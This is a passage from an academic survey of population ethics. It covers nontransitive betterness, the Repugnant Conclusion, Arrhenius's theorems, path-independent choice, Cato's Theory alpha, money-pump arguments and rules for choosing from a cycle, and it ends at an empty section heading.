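At each step the pleasure lasts half as long and the pain twice as long, while the intensities change only slightly, so each life seems worse than the one before. But people who accept the original spectrum arguments should think the first life is bad, because mild pleasure can't make up for agony. For a similar reason, they should think the last life is good. So somewhere in the series, a life that isn't good comes right before a good one. Since each life is worse than the one before, the good life is worse than the life that isn't good.

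Nebel thinks this is impossible. If one person is tall and another is taller, the second must also be tall by the same standard, and "good" and "better" seem to work the same way. They also seem connected to what we have reason to want. If the goodness principle were false, it could be true that you should want x and should prefer y to x, but not true that you should want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could want x and prefer y to x without wanting y.

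Temkin denies that all such words behave like "tall". In a series of heads, each could have many more hairs than the one before but a slightly less even covering, until the final head has a large bald spot. Each head might be hairier than the previous one, although the first is hairy and the last is bald. Temkin's explanation is that being hairy and being hairier have different criteria. Nebel doubts that the criteria could differ so much, because if extra hair can make up for a slightly less even covering when we judge which of two heads is hairier, it should also count when we judge whether a head is hairy.

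An opponent of transitivity could keep both principles by saying that nothing is good or bad, only better or worse than something else. But a life of nothing but undeserved suffering is surely bad, and its badness seems to explain why it would be undesirable for anyone to live it.

A subtler reply is that what counts as better depends on a reference point. Nebel illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Adams's discussion of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Without that loss she might have had a happier life, but it would have contained little of what she came to care about. So it could be reasonable to hope beforehand that she would keep her sight and hearing, and also reasonable not to wish afterwards that she had. If our reference point changes as we move along a spectrum, our judgments need not conflict. Nebel answers that we can hold it fixed by supposing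 that we are deciding whether to create someone who would have one of the lives on the spectrum. Each life still seems worse than the one before, and the last still seems better than the first.

Defenders of transitivity can't avoid the example simply by saying that some neighbouring lives are on a par. Nebel argues that if one of two comparable lives is bad and the other isn't, the bad one must be worse. So if each life is either worse than the one before or on a par with it, the last life must be bad because the first is. Someone who believes in parity could reply that a life can be on a par with a neutral one, and so be neither good, bad nor exactly neutral. A slightly bad life might then be on a par with such a life.

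Nebel tentatively favours the sorites diagnosis, because the mixed series contains a sorites about the word "bad". A small change in intensity doesn't seem able to turn a life that isn't bad into a bad one when its pleasure also becomes twice as long and its pain half as long. Repeating this reasoning from the last life back to the first would show that the first life isn't bad. Nebel compares this to health. Slightly higher blood sugar shouldn't make you unhealthy if your blood pressure greatly improves, but a long series of such trades could leave you with dangerously high blood sugar. We therefore have to reject the general claim that such a trade never makes a healthy person unhealthy, even if we can't say exactly where it fails.

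The best reply to Nebel is probably that the goodness principle presupposes the transitivity it is supposed to support. Suppose that a good life is one that is better than a neutral life. The principle is then that if y is better than x, and x is better than a neutral life, y is better than a neutral life. This is an instance of transitivity, so Temkin and Rachels have no reason to accept it. Similarly, if wanting something means preferring it to something neutral, then someone who wants x, prefers y to x and doesn't want y just has nontransitive preferences, which Nebel agrees people can have.

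This reply is consistent, but it means that opponents of transitivity can no longer infer that a good life is better than one that isn't good, which had seemed a safe inference. They also have to explain why a change that makes a life worse can turn it from not good into good. Saying that "good" and "better" have different criteria describes this result but doesn't make it much easier to believe.

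The same construction is less persuasive for whole populations. The first population might contain 1,000 people at −100 and a vast number at 1, and the last might contain 1,000 people at 100 and a vast number at −1. Many people would say both are bad, because they don't think excellent lives for some can make up for bad lives for so many others. The series would then contain no good population that could pose a problem for them, whatever they thought about transitivity.

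## Whether giving up transitivity removes the conflict

Few philosophers strongly advocate giving up transitivity, as Sakamoto notes, but the option is attractive because it seems to let us keep every judgment about A, A+ and Z. Logically, it does. Suppose that A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. If "better than" need not be transitive, no two of these judgments settle the remaining comparison, so we can accept all three without contradiction.

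Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, confirmed this with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program that can also search for proofs and for small models in which a set of claims is true. They used the populations from Parfit's original paradox, but the logic is the same for ours. When they assumed transitivity, the program proved that the three judgments contradict one another. Without that assumption, it found a model with three possible worlds in which all three judgments are true.

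### Conditions weaker than transitivity

Parent and Benzmüller also tested several weaker conditions, including quasi-transitivity, acyclicity and the interval order condition, which allows ties like the coffee drinker's but is stricter than quasi-transitivity. Their system defines "better" in terms of which worlds are best, so they repeated the tests under three rules for which worlds count as best. Under the "optimal" rule, a world is best if it is at least as good as every other. Under the "maximal" rule, it is best if no other world is better. The third rule, from the philosopher David Lewis, also covers cases in which worlds keep getting better without end.

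| Condition | Optimal rule | Maximal rule | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Contradiction | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | Contradiction |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | Consistent |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The results for quasi-transitivity are surprising, because if A is better than Z and Z is better than A+, quasi-transitivity makes A better than A+, which contradicts the judgment that A+ is at least as good as A. They arise because Parent and Benzmüller impose their conditions on possible worlds, whereas A, A+ and Z are descriptions, and several worlds can fit the same description. If exactly one world fits each description, quasi-transitivity leads to a contradiction under all three rules. A population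 axiology ranks each population as a single item, so of these four conditions only acyclicity avoids the paradox.

The exception for infinitely many worlds doesn't help much either. It requires an endless series of worlds, each better than the last, that all fit the description of Z, but we have fixed how many people Z contains and how well off they are. Parent and Benzmüller themselves call this exception questionable.

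They define Suzumura's condition but don't test it on the paradox, which is easy to do by hand. The three judgments form a cycle that the condition forbids if A+ is at least as good as A, but not if A+ and A are unranked.

### Arrhenius's proof without transitivity

Acyclicity helps only because the judgment about A+ is weaker than a strict "better". The argument through A* uses a strict "better" at every step, and Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, turns it into a theorem that doesn't assume transitivity. The theorem is that no ranking satisfies all four of Quality, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, Dominance Addition and Maximality. Maximality requires every finite set of populations to contain at least one that is not worse than any other in the set.

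The proof uses the cycle that results from adding Quality to Ng's argument: A* is better than A, Z is better than A*, and A is better than Z. (We can assume that Quality holds for A because the argument works for any population of excellent lives.) Each population in the set containing A, A* and Z is therefore worse than another in the set, which violates Maximality.

The theorem assumes very little about the ranking, which can be incomplete and can even rank the same two populations differently in different sets, as long as the three principles hold within each set. Maximality also allows circles if some population outside the circle is not worse than any other. If a fourth population were better than A, A* and Z, the circle among those three would not violate Maximality.

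Temkin or Rachels could respond by giving up Maximality as well. The three principles are consistent with one another, and the circle follows if they are all true. But giving up Maximality is a larger concession than it first appears. Besides accepting that we can't always infer how two populations compare from how each compares with a third, we would have to accept that whichever of the three populations we pick, we could have picked a better one.

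As a claim purely about value, Maximality probably won't persuade anyone who already accepts that "better than" can run in a circle. If how good an option is depends on what it is compared with, there is no obvious reason why every set should contain an unbeaten option. Maximality is more compelling when we have to choose, because we must then pick one of the three.

### When every available act is wrong

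According to the simplest form of consequentialism, an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and wrong otherwise. If the only options are A, A* and Z, and each is worse than one of the others, every act is wrong.

One could accept this as a genuine moral dilemma and advise people not to get into such situations. Arrhenius finds the idea interesting but rejects it, because he thinks it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. He adapts a condition from the philosopher Jan Österberg:

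- **Separate Satisfiability:** In any situation, at least one available act would not be wrong.

Some people think a person can deserve a dilemma by acting wrongly beforehand. To allow for this, Arrhenius suggests a weaker version that covers only people who did nothing wrong leading up to the choice.

A consequentialist could instead say that when no act is right, none is wrong either. If we add an option in which 100,000 people live at −100, it is clearly worse than A, A* and Z. But each of those three is still worse than another of them, so there is still no right act. The proposal then implies that choosing the terrible lives wouldn't be wrong, which is hard to believe.

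We could also stop ranking outcomes and state our principles directly in terms of wrong acts. Arrhenius shows that the conflict then returns. His second theorem is that no moral theory satisfies Separate Satisfiability together with these four principles:

- **Egalitarian Dominance for acts:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, it is wrong to choose the second when the first is available.
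- **Non-Anti-Egalitarianism for acts:** If it is wrong to choose a perfectly equal population, it is also wrong to choose an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare.
- **Dominance Addition for acts:** Suppose one population differs from another in that everyone is better off and there are extra lives worth living. If it is wrong to choose the improved and enlarged population, it is also wrong to choose the original.
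- **Quality for acts:** For some population of excellent lives, if it is wrong to choose it, it is also wrong to choose any population of lives barely worth living.

The last three principles imply only that if one act is wrong, so is another. We can't use them to show that any act is wrong unless some act is wrong for a separate reason. The proof therefore needs a fourth option, D, with the same number of people as Z, each slightly better off.

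| Option | Lives | Why it is wrong to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 100,000 at 3 | Everyone is better off in D |
| A* | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | Choosing Z is wrong, and Z is equal and has a higher total |
| A | 1,000 at 100 | Choosing A* is wrong, and A* has better-off people and extra good lives |
| D | 100,000 at 4 | Choosing A is wrong, and the lives in D are barely worth living |

All four acts are wrong, which violates Separate Satisfiability.

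The proof's "if this is wrong, so is that" principles work much like transitivity, although the proof does not assume that "better than" is transitive. They imply that if Z is wrong, so is A*; if A* is wrong, so is A; and if A is wrong, so is D. Anyone who shares Temkin's view will want to reject one of these steps. A* may be wrong because Z is available and would avoid A*'s inequality, but this reason does not apply to A, which has no inequality. So A could be permissible even though A* is not.

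Arrhenius admits that Dominance Addition is the weakest principle, and that its version for acts may not be sensitive enough to context. He therefore suggests replacing it with two principles that seem safe whatever other options are available. Roughly, it is wrong to add a certain number of horrible lives when one could add lives worth living instead, or to give one person a tiny benefit when one could give a vast number of people a huge one. He reports that a similar theorem still holds, using a version of Quality and a weaker egalitarian condition. The two new principles resemble Weak Non-Sadism and General Non-Extreme Priority from his sixth theorem, so anyone who doubted those conditions will have similar doubts here.

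### Boonin-Vail and Parfit on what we ought to choose

David Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, had been more hopeful about moving from outcomes to acts. He argued that the serious moral challenge comes from a paradox about what we ought to choose, and that this paradox has a solution. Parfit's paradox about which outcomes are better could then remain unsolved without much trouble.

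Boonin-Vail's solution depends on attending to what else is available. Suppose we make four judgments:

- If only A and A+ are available, A+ is permissible.
- If only A+ and Z are available, we ought to choose Z.
- If only A and Z are available, we ought to choose A.
- If all three are available, we ought to choose A.

These judgments concern four different menus, so they don't contradict one another unless we add a principle that connects the menus. The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed that if x is permissible when the alternative is y, and y is permissible when the alternative is z, then x is permissible when all three are available. Z is permissible against A+, and A+ is permissible against A, so on this principle Z would be permissible when all three populations are available.

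Parfit (1996) gives a convincing counterexample to principles of this kind in *Acts and Outcomes*. A woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and both choices are permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would be wrong to have the child with the disability, but still permissible to have no child. Parfit's other example is a rescue. You could save a stranger's arm at great cost to yourself, which would be admirable but not required. If you could save both arms at the same cost, it would be wrong to save only one, but still permissible to do nothing.

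Parfit therefore agrees that Boonin-Vail can solve the paradox about choice. He doesn't think this involves giving up transitivity, because he distinguishes "better than" from "a better choice than, given these options", and takes both relations to be transitive. But he denies that the solution makes his own paradox harmless. The solution shows that we can consistently believe it would be worse to choose Z than A, but it gives us no reason to believe this. If the paradox persuades us that Z is the better outcome, we need to explain why it would be worse to bring Z about.

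Sometimes we can explain why it would be wrong to produce the better outcome, as when doing so would violate somebody's rights. But Parfit points out that no moral rule forbids having more than two children. If the outcome would be better with four children each, it is hard to see why having them would be wrong.

Boonin-Vail appeals to Jan Narveson's idea that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Parfit replies that this idea fails for acts as well as outcomes. A policy of using up resources might lower the quality of life in the distant future but be worse for nobody, because it would also change who is born. We would still have a moral reason not to adopt it.

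Boonin-Vail also argues, more cautiously, that Parfit's paradox shows at most that Z is not worse than A, so A is at least as good as Z and may be better, which is enough to make A the better choice. Parfit replies that if the original people also gain when the others are added, as they do in A*, related arguments lead to the conclusion that Z is better than A.

Arrhenius thinks Parfit's main reply begs the question. We can defend choosing A over Z by pointing out that everyone in A has an excellent life while everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, without having to say that the same facts are decisive when other options are available. Parfit's demand is fair to someone who already accepts that Z is better, but most people who want to choose A would not accept that.

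Arrhenius disagrees with Boonin-Vail for a different reason. He argues that his own theorem about wrong acts also applies to Boonin-Vail's view. If we ought to choose A when A, A* and Z are all available, then A* is wrong and A is not, which violates Dominance Addition for acts.

### Stewart and the order of assessment

The philosopher Rush Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, identifies another cost of Boonin-Vail's solution, this time using A+ and the much weaker principle of Mere Addition. Instead of starting with a ranking, Stewart starts with a choice function. The only consistency condition is Path Independence. Suppose we split a menu into parts, keep the permissible options from each part, and then choose among those that remain. However we split the menu, the result must be the same as choosing from all the options at once. If C(S) is the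 set of permissible options on menu S, then for any two menus S and T:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

The population principles now apply to choices between two options. Mere Addition implies that A+ is permissible when the alternative is A. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that only Z is permissible when the alternative is A+.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Z is not permissible when the alternative is A, so that only A is. We can then assess the three populations in two different orders:

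- **Start with Z and A+.** Only Z remains. We then compare Z with A, and only A remains. So A is the only permissible option.
- **Start with A and Z.** Only A remains. We then compare A with A+, and A+ is permissible. So A is not the only permissible option.

Path Independence requires the same answer both times, so the supposition is false, and Z is permissible when the alternative is A. This is weaker than the usual Repugnant Conclusion, because it doesn't imply that Z is better or that we have to choose it. But Ng thought even "not worse" was repugnant enough to count, and many people would say choosing Z over A is wrong.

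Path Independence is equivalent to Property alpha and Aizerman's Axiom together. Under Property alpha, a permissible option stays permissible when others are removed. Under Aizerman's Axiom, removing impermissible options never makes another impermissible option permissible. Boonin-Vail's four judgments violate Aizerman's Axiom because A+ and Z are both impermissible when all three populations are available, but A+ becomes permissible when Z is removed.

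Parfit's example of the child doesn't show that the order of assessment can matter morally, so a defender of Boonin-Vail's solution needs a different reason to think it can. When all three options are available, the woman may have no child or have the child without the disability, and she reaches that answer whichever pair she considers first. The example therefore refutes Kavka's principle but satisfies Path Independence. Stewart also points out that people whose choices depend on the order are open to manipulation by whoever controls it.

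### What this means for incomplete rankings

Path Independence doesn't require a complete ranking. If a ranking is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked, and we may choose any option unless another available option is better, our choices will satisfy Path Independence. Stewart's result therefore applies to people who hope to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by leaving A and Z unranked. If they accept Mere Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, they have to permit Z. Of the critical ranges discussed earlier, the range from 0 to 10 permits Z, and the range from 5 to 10 rules it out but violates Mere Addition.

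The same is true of people who are undecided between several complete rankings. Choices satisfy Path Independence exactly when, for some set of complete, transitive rankings, the permissible options are those that come top, or tie for top, on at least one of them. For example, someone might regard both the total view and the average view as legitimate. The total view ranks Z above A and the average view ranks A above Z, so both populations are permissible.

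This gives another explanation of Stewart's result. If A+ is permissible against A, at least one legitimate ranking puts A+ at least as high as A. If A+ is impermissible against Z, every legitimate ranking puts Z above A+. The ranking that puts A+ at least as high as A therefore also puts Z above A, which makes Z permissible.

Choosing in this way can differ from choosing whatever is not worse than anything else. If one ranking puts x above y and y above z, and another reverses the order, y comes second on both, so it is never permissible. But neither x nor z is better than y on both rankings. Stewart's result therefore covers some theories that no single ranking can represent, even an incomplete one.

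### Cato's Theory alpha

The economist Susumu Cato found that the paradox arises even under a weaker condition than Path Independence. Say that one option is better than another whenever it is the only permissible choice between the two. If this relation is quasi-transitive, and only A is permissible against Z and only Z against A+, then only A is permissible against A+, which contradicts Mere Addition.

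Cato also gives two conditions on choice that together ensure quasi-transitivity and are weaker than Path Independence. One is a weakened form of Property alpha. Under the other, if two options are both permissible on a menu, adding more options can't make one of them the only permissible choice. The proof applies these conditions only to menus of two or three options, so we can't avoid it by objecting that Path Independence is too demanding for choices among a million populations.

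Acyclicity is not enough for the paradox, however, and Cato proves this by constructing an acyclic ranking that avoids it. The ranking uses the idea of an extension, which is a population that contains all the lives in another population, at the same welfare levels, plus some more. A+ is an extension of A, for example. On Cato's Theory alpha, X is better than Y in only two cases:

- X and Y are the same size, and X has higher total welfare.
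- X is smaller than Y, X has higher average welfare, and Y is not an extension of X.

Applying this to our example gives the following results:

| Comparison | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and Z | A is smaller and has a higher average, 100 against 3 | A is better |
| Z and A+ | They are the same size, and Z has a higher total, 300,000 against 199,000 | Z is better |
| A and A+ | A is smaller, but A+ is an extension of it | Unranked |

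The theory satisfies Mere Addition, because it never ranks a population above its own extension. It also satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It isn't quasi-transitive, since A is better than Z and Z is better than A+, but A is not better than A+.

The ranking has no cycles. A better population is never larger than a worse one, so all the populations in a cycle would have to be the same size. Each would then have a higher total than the next, so the first would have a higher total than itself, which is impossible.

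### What Theory alpha costs

A is smaller than A* and has a much higher average, 100 against 2. A* is not an extension of A, because the original 1,000 people are at 101 instead of 100. So A is better than A*, even though everyone in A is better off in A*. A+, however, is not worse than A. Improving the lives of the best-off thousand people in A+ therefore turns a population that is not worse than A into one that is worse.

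Arrhenius's theorem implies that no acyclic ranking satisfies Quality, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and Dominance Addition together, so the theory had to violate at least one of them. But it is odd to reject Dominance Addition while keeping Mere Addition. The main reason for accepting Mere Addition was that nobody in A+ has a complaint, and the original people have even less to complain about in A*.

We could soften this result by widening the exception for extensions. Suppose a smaller population never counted as better than a larger one that matched each of its lives with one at least as good and added other lives worth living. A and A* would then be unranked, so A* would still not be better than A. The proof that there are no circles would still work, because it depends only on size.

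A more basic problem is that the theory never ranks a larger population above a smaller one, so it does not rank a million people at 100 above one person at −100. The two are unranked, so if we may choose any option that is not worse than another, we may choose the single life of torment. The definition of an extension also covers bad lives, so adding 1,000 people at −100 to A does not make it worse. Limiting extensions to added lives worth living would fix the second problem but not the first.

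Theory alpha also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, for much the same reason as the average view. Adding one life at −10 to A leaves a higher average and a smaller population than adding 100 lives at 3, so on this theory it is better to add the bad life.

Cato describes a variant that avoids this by comparing the worst-off people instead of the averages. Adding bad lives can then never be better than adding good ones, because it never produces a higher minimum or, in a population of the same size, a higher total. The variant gives the same results for A, A+ and Z, and also ranks A above A*. But a single person can settle a comparison. For example, the variant ranks a population of one person at 3 above a population with a million people at 1,000 and one at 2, because 3 is higher than 2.

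Acyclicity is still compatible with Mere Addition, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. One example is enough to prove this, however strange it is. But these results suggest that it is much easier to find a consistent view than a plausible one.

### Frick's view

Johann Frick defends the same choices as Boonin-Vail, with an explanation much like Temkin's account of the inequality in A+. Frick thinks A+ is unjust when Z is available but not when A is the only alternative. If all three populations are available, A is therefore best, Z is second and A+ is last. If Z is unavailable, A+ is permissible.

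Stewart considers two ways to make this precise. One is to describe the options more finely, so that "A+ when Z is available" is a different option from "A+ when only A is available". This is much like Voorhoeve's suggestion and has the same drawback of ruling out very little.

The other approach is to give each menu its own transitive ranking. Without further limits, this allows any choices at all, because we can invent a ranking for each menu that puts the chosen options at the top. So we need a rule that connects the rankings of different menus.

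Cato suggests a rule called nestedness. If x is at least as good as y on a large menu, it must remain so on any smaller menu that contains both. Frick's choices can satisfy this rule, because A is above A+ on the larger menu and can tie with it on the smaller one. The choices don't require rankings that change with the menu, because they also follow from a single acyclic ranking on which A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A and A+ are unranked, as in Theory alpha. Frick adds a reason for choosing this way.

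That reason also depends on what the chooser knows. If someone knows that they will be offered all three populations one after another, Frick thinks they should judge each one as if all three were available together. A+ would then be impermissible even while they are comparing it only with A. (Sequences of choices raise further problems, which the next section discusses.)

The view becomes harder to defend if we replace A+ with A*. When only A and A* are available, Dominance Addition favours A*, so we would expect choosing A to be wrong. When Z is also available, Frick's reasoning implies that A* is unjust and A is the right choice. Removing Z, which we shouldn't choose anyway, would turn A from the right choice into a wrong one. This violates Property alpha as well as Aizerman's Axiom. We could avoid the problem by saying that A is permissible against A*, but we would have to give up Dominance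 Addition.

It is also unclear whose complaint the injustice represents. The 99,000 people at 1 could have been at 3, but the recommended choice is A, in which they never exist. Someone who holds Frick's view can reply that people who never exist are deprived of nothing, whereas people who exist at 1 have been treated unfairly if they could have had 3. That reply explains why we might choose A, but it also means rejecting A* on behalf of people who have lives worth living in it and would not exist in A.

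## Choosing when the ranking runs in a circle

Someone who gives up transitivity can believe that A* is better than A, that Z is better than A*, and that A is better than Z. That person may still have to choose one of them. If we must always produce the best outcome, every choice is wrong, because each of the three populations is worse than another. The same problem arises for many theories that also give weight to rights and promises. As Arrhenius points out in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, they require us to produce the best outcome when no right or promise is at stake, and none is at stake here.

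The repaired rule, on which no act is wrong unless some act is right, doesn't even forbid a fourth option in which 100,000 people live at −100. If the fourth option were instead 100,000 people at 102, it would be better than A, A* and Z, so choosing it would be right and the other acts would be wrong. The other three would still form a circle, but that wouldn't affect which act is right.

### A planner who keeps swapping

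A money pump is a series of trades in which someone with circular preferences pays to end up where they began. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. Starting with the full professorship, the professor pays $20 each time to switch to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full one.

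We can build a similar case with populations. A planner has adopted A as the plan for a settlement that nobody lives in yet. Each change of plan uses up resources, which lowers the welfare of everyone who will live there by 0.1 points.

| Swap | Plan after the swap | Why it seems better than the previous plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 at 100.9 and 99,000 at 0.9 | The first thousand gain, and the added lives are worth living |
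| 2 | 100,000 at 2.8 | Everyone is equal, and the total is higher |
| 3 | 1,000 at 99.7 | The lives are excellent instead of barely worth living |

The planner has returned to A, except that everyone is 0.3 points worse off. After two more rounds everyone is at 99.1, and the pump then stops, because the next version of A* would add people at zero. The loss is small, but Gustafsson thinks its size doesn't matter, because accepting any loss to get what you knew you could keep without one is a sign that something is wrong with your preferences.

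Gustafsson also considers whether such offers are possible. If people could have come into existence only through the exact history that produced them, the same extra people could not appear at different points in a series of swaps. Gustafsson finds this view of how people come into existence no more plausible than the claim that each of us could die in only one way. In any case, the principles behind this circle depend only on the number of people and their welfare levels, so the plans need not contain the same people.

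### Planners with foresight

The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that someone who foresees the whole series of offers can stop the pump. Such a planner can work out which swap to refuse by reasoning backwards from the last offer. It is not the first swap, even though that one starts a series that leads back to A at a loss. To keep the figures simple, suppose that only the return to A involves a loss, and that it leaves 1,000 people at 99, an outcome we can call A−.

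At the third offer, the planner would give up Z for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A−, while refusing it means keeping A*, which is better than A−, so the planner would refuse. Accepting the first offer then leads to A*, which is better than A, so the planner makes that one swap and pays nothing.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz described the first pump that defeats this reasoning. Its persistent exploiter makes the same three offers but repeats any offer that the planner refuses, up to three offers in all. If the planner accepts the first offer and refuses the second, the exploiter offers Z again, and the planner takes it because no more offers will follow. At the second offer, therefore, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to Z. Refusing the first offer would also lead to Z, by a similar route. A− is better than Z, so the planner makes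 all three swaps and pays.

That argument depends on what the planner would do after refusing the first offer, and refusing is supposed to be irrational. A planner who has just acted irrationally may have no reason to expect to choose rationally later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by asking for payment at the start. The planner again begins with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

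| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay to keep A | A− | Z, by accepting offer 2 | A− |
| 2. Swap A for Z | Z | A*, by accepting offer 3 | Z |
| 3. Swap A for A* | A* | A | A* |

The planner accepts A− at the first offer, although refusing all three offers would have kept A. This time we needn't assume that the planner would stay rational after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The planner can then still expect to choose rationally, and so will take Z at the second offer, because refusing would lead to A*, which is worse than Z. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to Z, which is worse than A−, so refusing it isn't rational, contrary to what we supposed.

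With money, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until the victim pays over a million dollars. There is less room to do this with populations, because the added people in A* can lose only one point of welfare before their lives stop being worth living.

In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) lists Frick among the philosophers who still rely on foresight. But Frick's view that we should judge every option in a known sequence as if all were available together suggests another defence. A planner who ranks A first throughout will refuse every offer. The difficulty is that at the third offer, when only A and A* are left, the planner has to keep treating A as better because of Z, which is no longer available.

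Resolute planners, who decide at the start to keep A and then stick to the decision, face the same difficulty. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit them but argues that rationality does not require such resolve. A defender of circular preferences needs only to claim that rationality permits it. Even if it does, a resolute planner must turn down A* at the third offer while believing it is better than A.

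The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a different safeguard, called self-regulation, under which you avoid, if you can, any choice that might lead to a result you would not have picked from all those available at the start. Nobody would pick A− when A was available, so the planner refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the argument against refusing the first offer applies to this planner too, and adds a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop. The planner holds a lottery with equal chances of A, A* and Z, and can pay a small charge before the draw to receive no offers. Otherwise, after the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap the result for the one the planner thinks better, at twice the charge. The planner would always accept, and the three populations would remain equally likely after the swaps, so refusing to pay at the start gives the same lottery at twice the charge. Both options are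 worse than the free lottery, so self-regulation rules out neither, and the planner pays the smaller charge.

### From preferences to value

Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, describes the targets of money pumps as beliefs and preferences, whereas the circle of A, A* and Z is a claim about which populations are better. Applying a money pump to the circle therefore requires a link between preference and betterness, such as the philosopher A. C. Ewing's definition of "better" as "what ought to be preferred". On this definition, if betterness runs in a circle, our preferences ought to as well. If circular preferences are irrational, it then follows that we ought to be irrational, which is a good reason to deny that betterness is circular.

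But the link can also support the case against transitivity. Arrhenius suggests that what we ought to prefer may depend on what else is available, in which case Ewing's definition would help explain why "better than" is not transitive. The step from being exploitable to being irrational is also open to doubt. Rabinowicz questioned it in 2000, and he and Gustafsson leave the issue aside in their joint paper. Even a successful pump would not show which of the three judgments to give up.

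Rachels rejects the money-pump objection because he thinks a rational person won't go round the circle, for the same reason that they won't put dollar bills down the garbage disposal. The objection assumes that rational people always prefer what is better and act on that preference, and Rachels would give up this assumption along with transitivity. Temkin similarly says that the money pump shows only that it can be irrational to keep nontransitive preferences and repeatedly act on them.

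In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield argues that these replies miss the full force of the objection. Suppose you can choose any pain on a spectrum from torture to a mosquito bite, at no charge. You find that every option is worse than some other, and conclude that you may as well pick at random. You could end up with a month of excruciating torture. Wanting to avoid wasting money doesn't protect you here, so opponents of transitivity need to say how a reasonable person would choose.

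### Rules for choosing from a circle

The rules that philosophers have proposed give different answers when A, A−, A* and Z are all available:

| Rule | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose only what nothing else is better than | Nothing | It gives no guidance |
| Schwartz's first rule | All four | It permits A−, though everyone in it would be better off in A |
| Uncovered-choice rule | A, A* and Z | It permits Z, and it can permit an option that becomes impermissible when others are removed |
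| Carlson's rule | A, A* or Z, depending on where we start | The starting point may be arbitrary |

Thomas Schwartz proposed the second and third rules. The second permits every option in the smallest group for which no outside option is better than any member. A− belongs to the group because it is better than Z, which is better than A*, which is better than A. The uncovered-choice rule excludes an option X if some other option is better than both X and everything X is better than. It excludes A− because A is better than both A− and Z, the only option that A− is better than.

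Both of Schwartz's rules forbid the population at −100, so they improve on the repaired form of consequentialism. But they still permit choosing Z, which may disappoint anyone who gave up transitivity to avoid having to choose it. The uncovered-choice rule also fails to stop the original money pump. A planner can permissibly set out to reach Z and make two swaps, after which only Z and A− remain. A− is better than Z, and the rule no longer excludes A− because A is no longer available.

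Carlson designed his rule for a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone wears a device that gives electric shocks. Each increase in the setting is too small to notice but brings more money. The rule is to choose the latest setting that you prefer to every earlier one. If the populations are listed in the order A, A*, Z, the rule selects A*, because Z is better than A* but not better than A. If the order is A*, Z, A, it selects Z, and if the order is Z, A, A*, it selects A. Carlson argues that a setting with no shock is a natural starting point. Handfield sees nothing special about that setting except that it is the status quo, and a set of possible populations may not include a status quo.

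### Staying out of the situation

Perhaps there is no good rule because a circle is a real moral dilemma. We could then keep our judgments about populations, use them whenever they don't form a circle, and try to avoid situations in which they do. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) compares such views with a well-known reading of the novel *Sophie's Choice*. Sophie must choose which of her two children the Nazis will spare, or they will kill both. On this reading, she acts wrongly whichever child she saves, but she has compelling reasons not to let both die. Likewise, people caught in a circle would still have strong reasons not to choose the population at −100.

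Arrhenius rejects dilemmas of this kind because he thinks it should always be possible to avoid acting wrongly. The advice to avoid them is also hard to follow, because to stay out of the choice between A, A* and Z, we would have to remove one of them in advance. If we remove Z, we should choose A*; if we remove A, we should choose Z; and if we remove A*, we should choose A. Deciding which option to remove is therefore the same choice again. The advice helps only if we can arrange a different set of options altogether.

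### Temkin's worry about practical reason

Temkin has long feared that the problem would extend beyond unusual cases. In 1987 he suggested that arguments against transitivity might be "a frontal assault on the intelligibility of consequentialist reasoning". By 1996 he thought that almost all choices between alternatives might lack a rational basis, and in 2012 he thought the problem threatened nearly every plausible moral and practical theory. In the reply to Horta, he doubts that theories based on duty or virtue avoid it, and reports that he and Morten Dahlback worked out an argument that such theories face their own spectrum arguments.

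Temkin's fear seems justified for choices like the one between A, A* and Z, but less so for choices in general. It could extend to other choices because we usually compare a few options and ignore the rest. If "better than" is not transitive, we may learn little about which option to choose from finding that one is better than another when a third is available, as one nearly always is. But the possibility of a circle doesn't show that most choices contain one, and a circle doesn't stop us from choosing when some option outside it is better than everything in it.

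### Choosing a point on the spectrum

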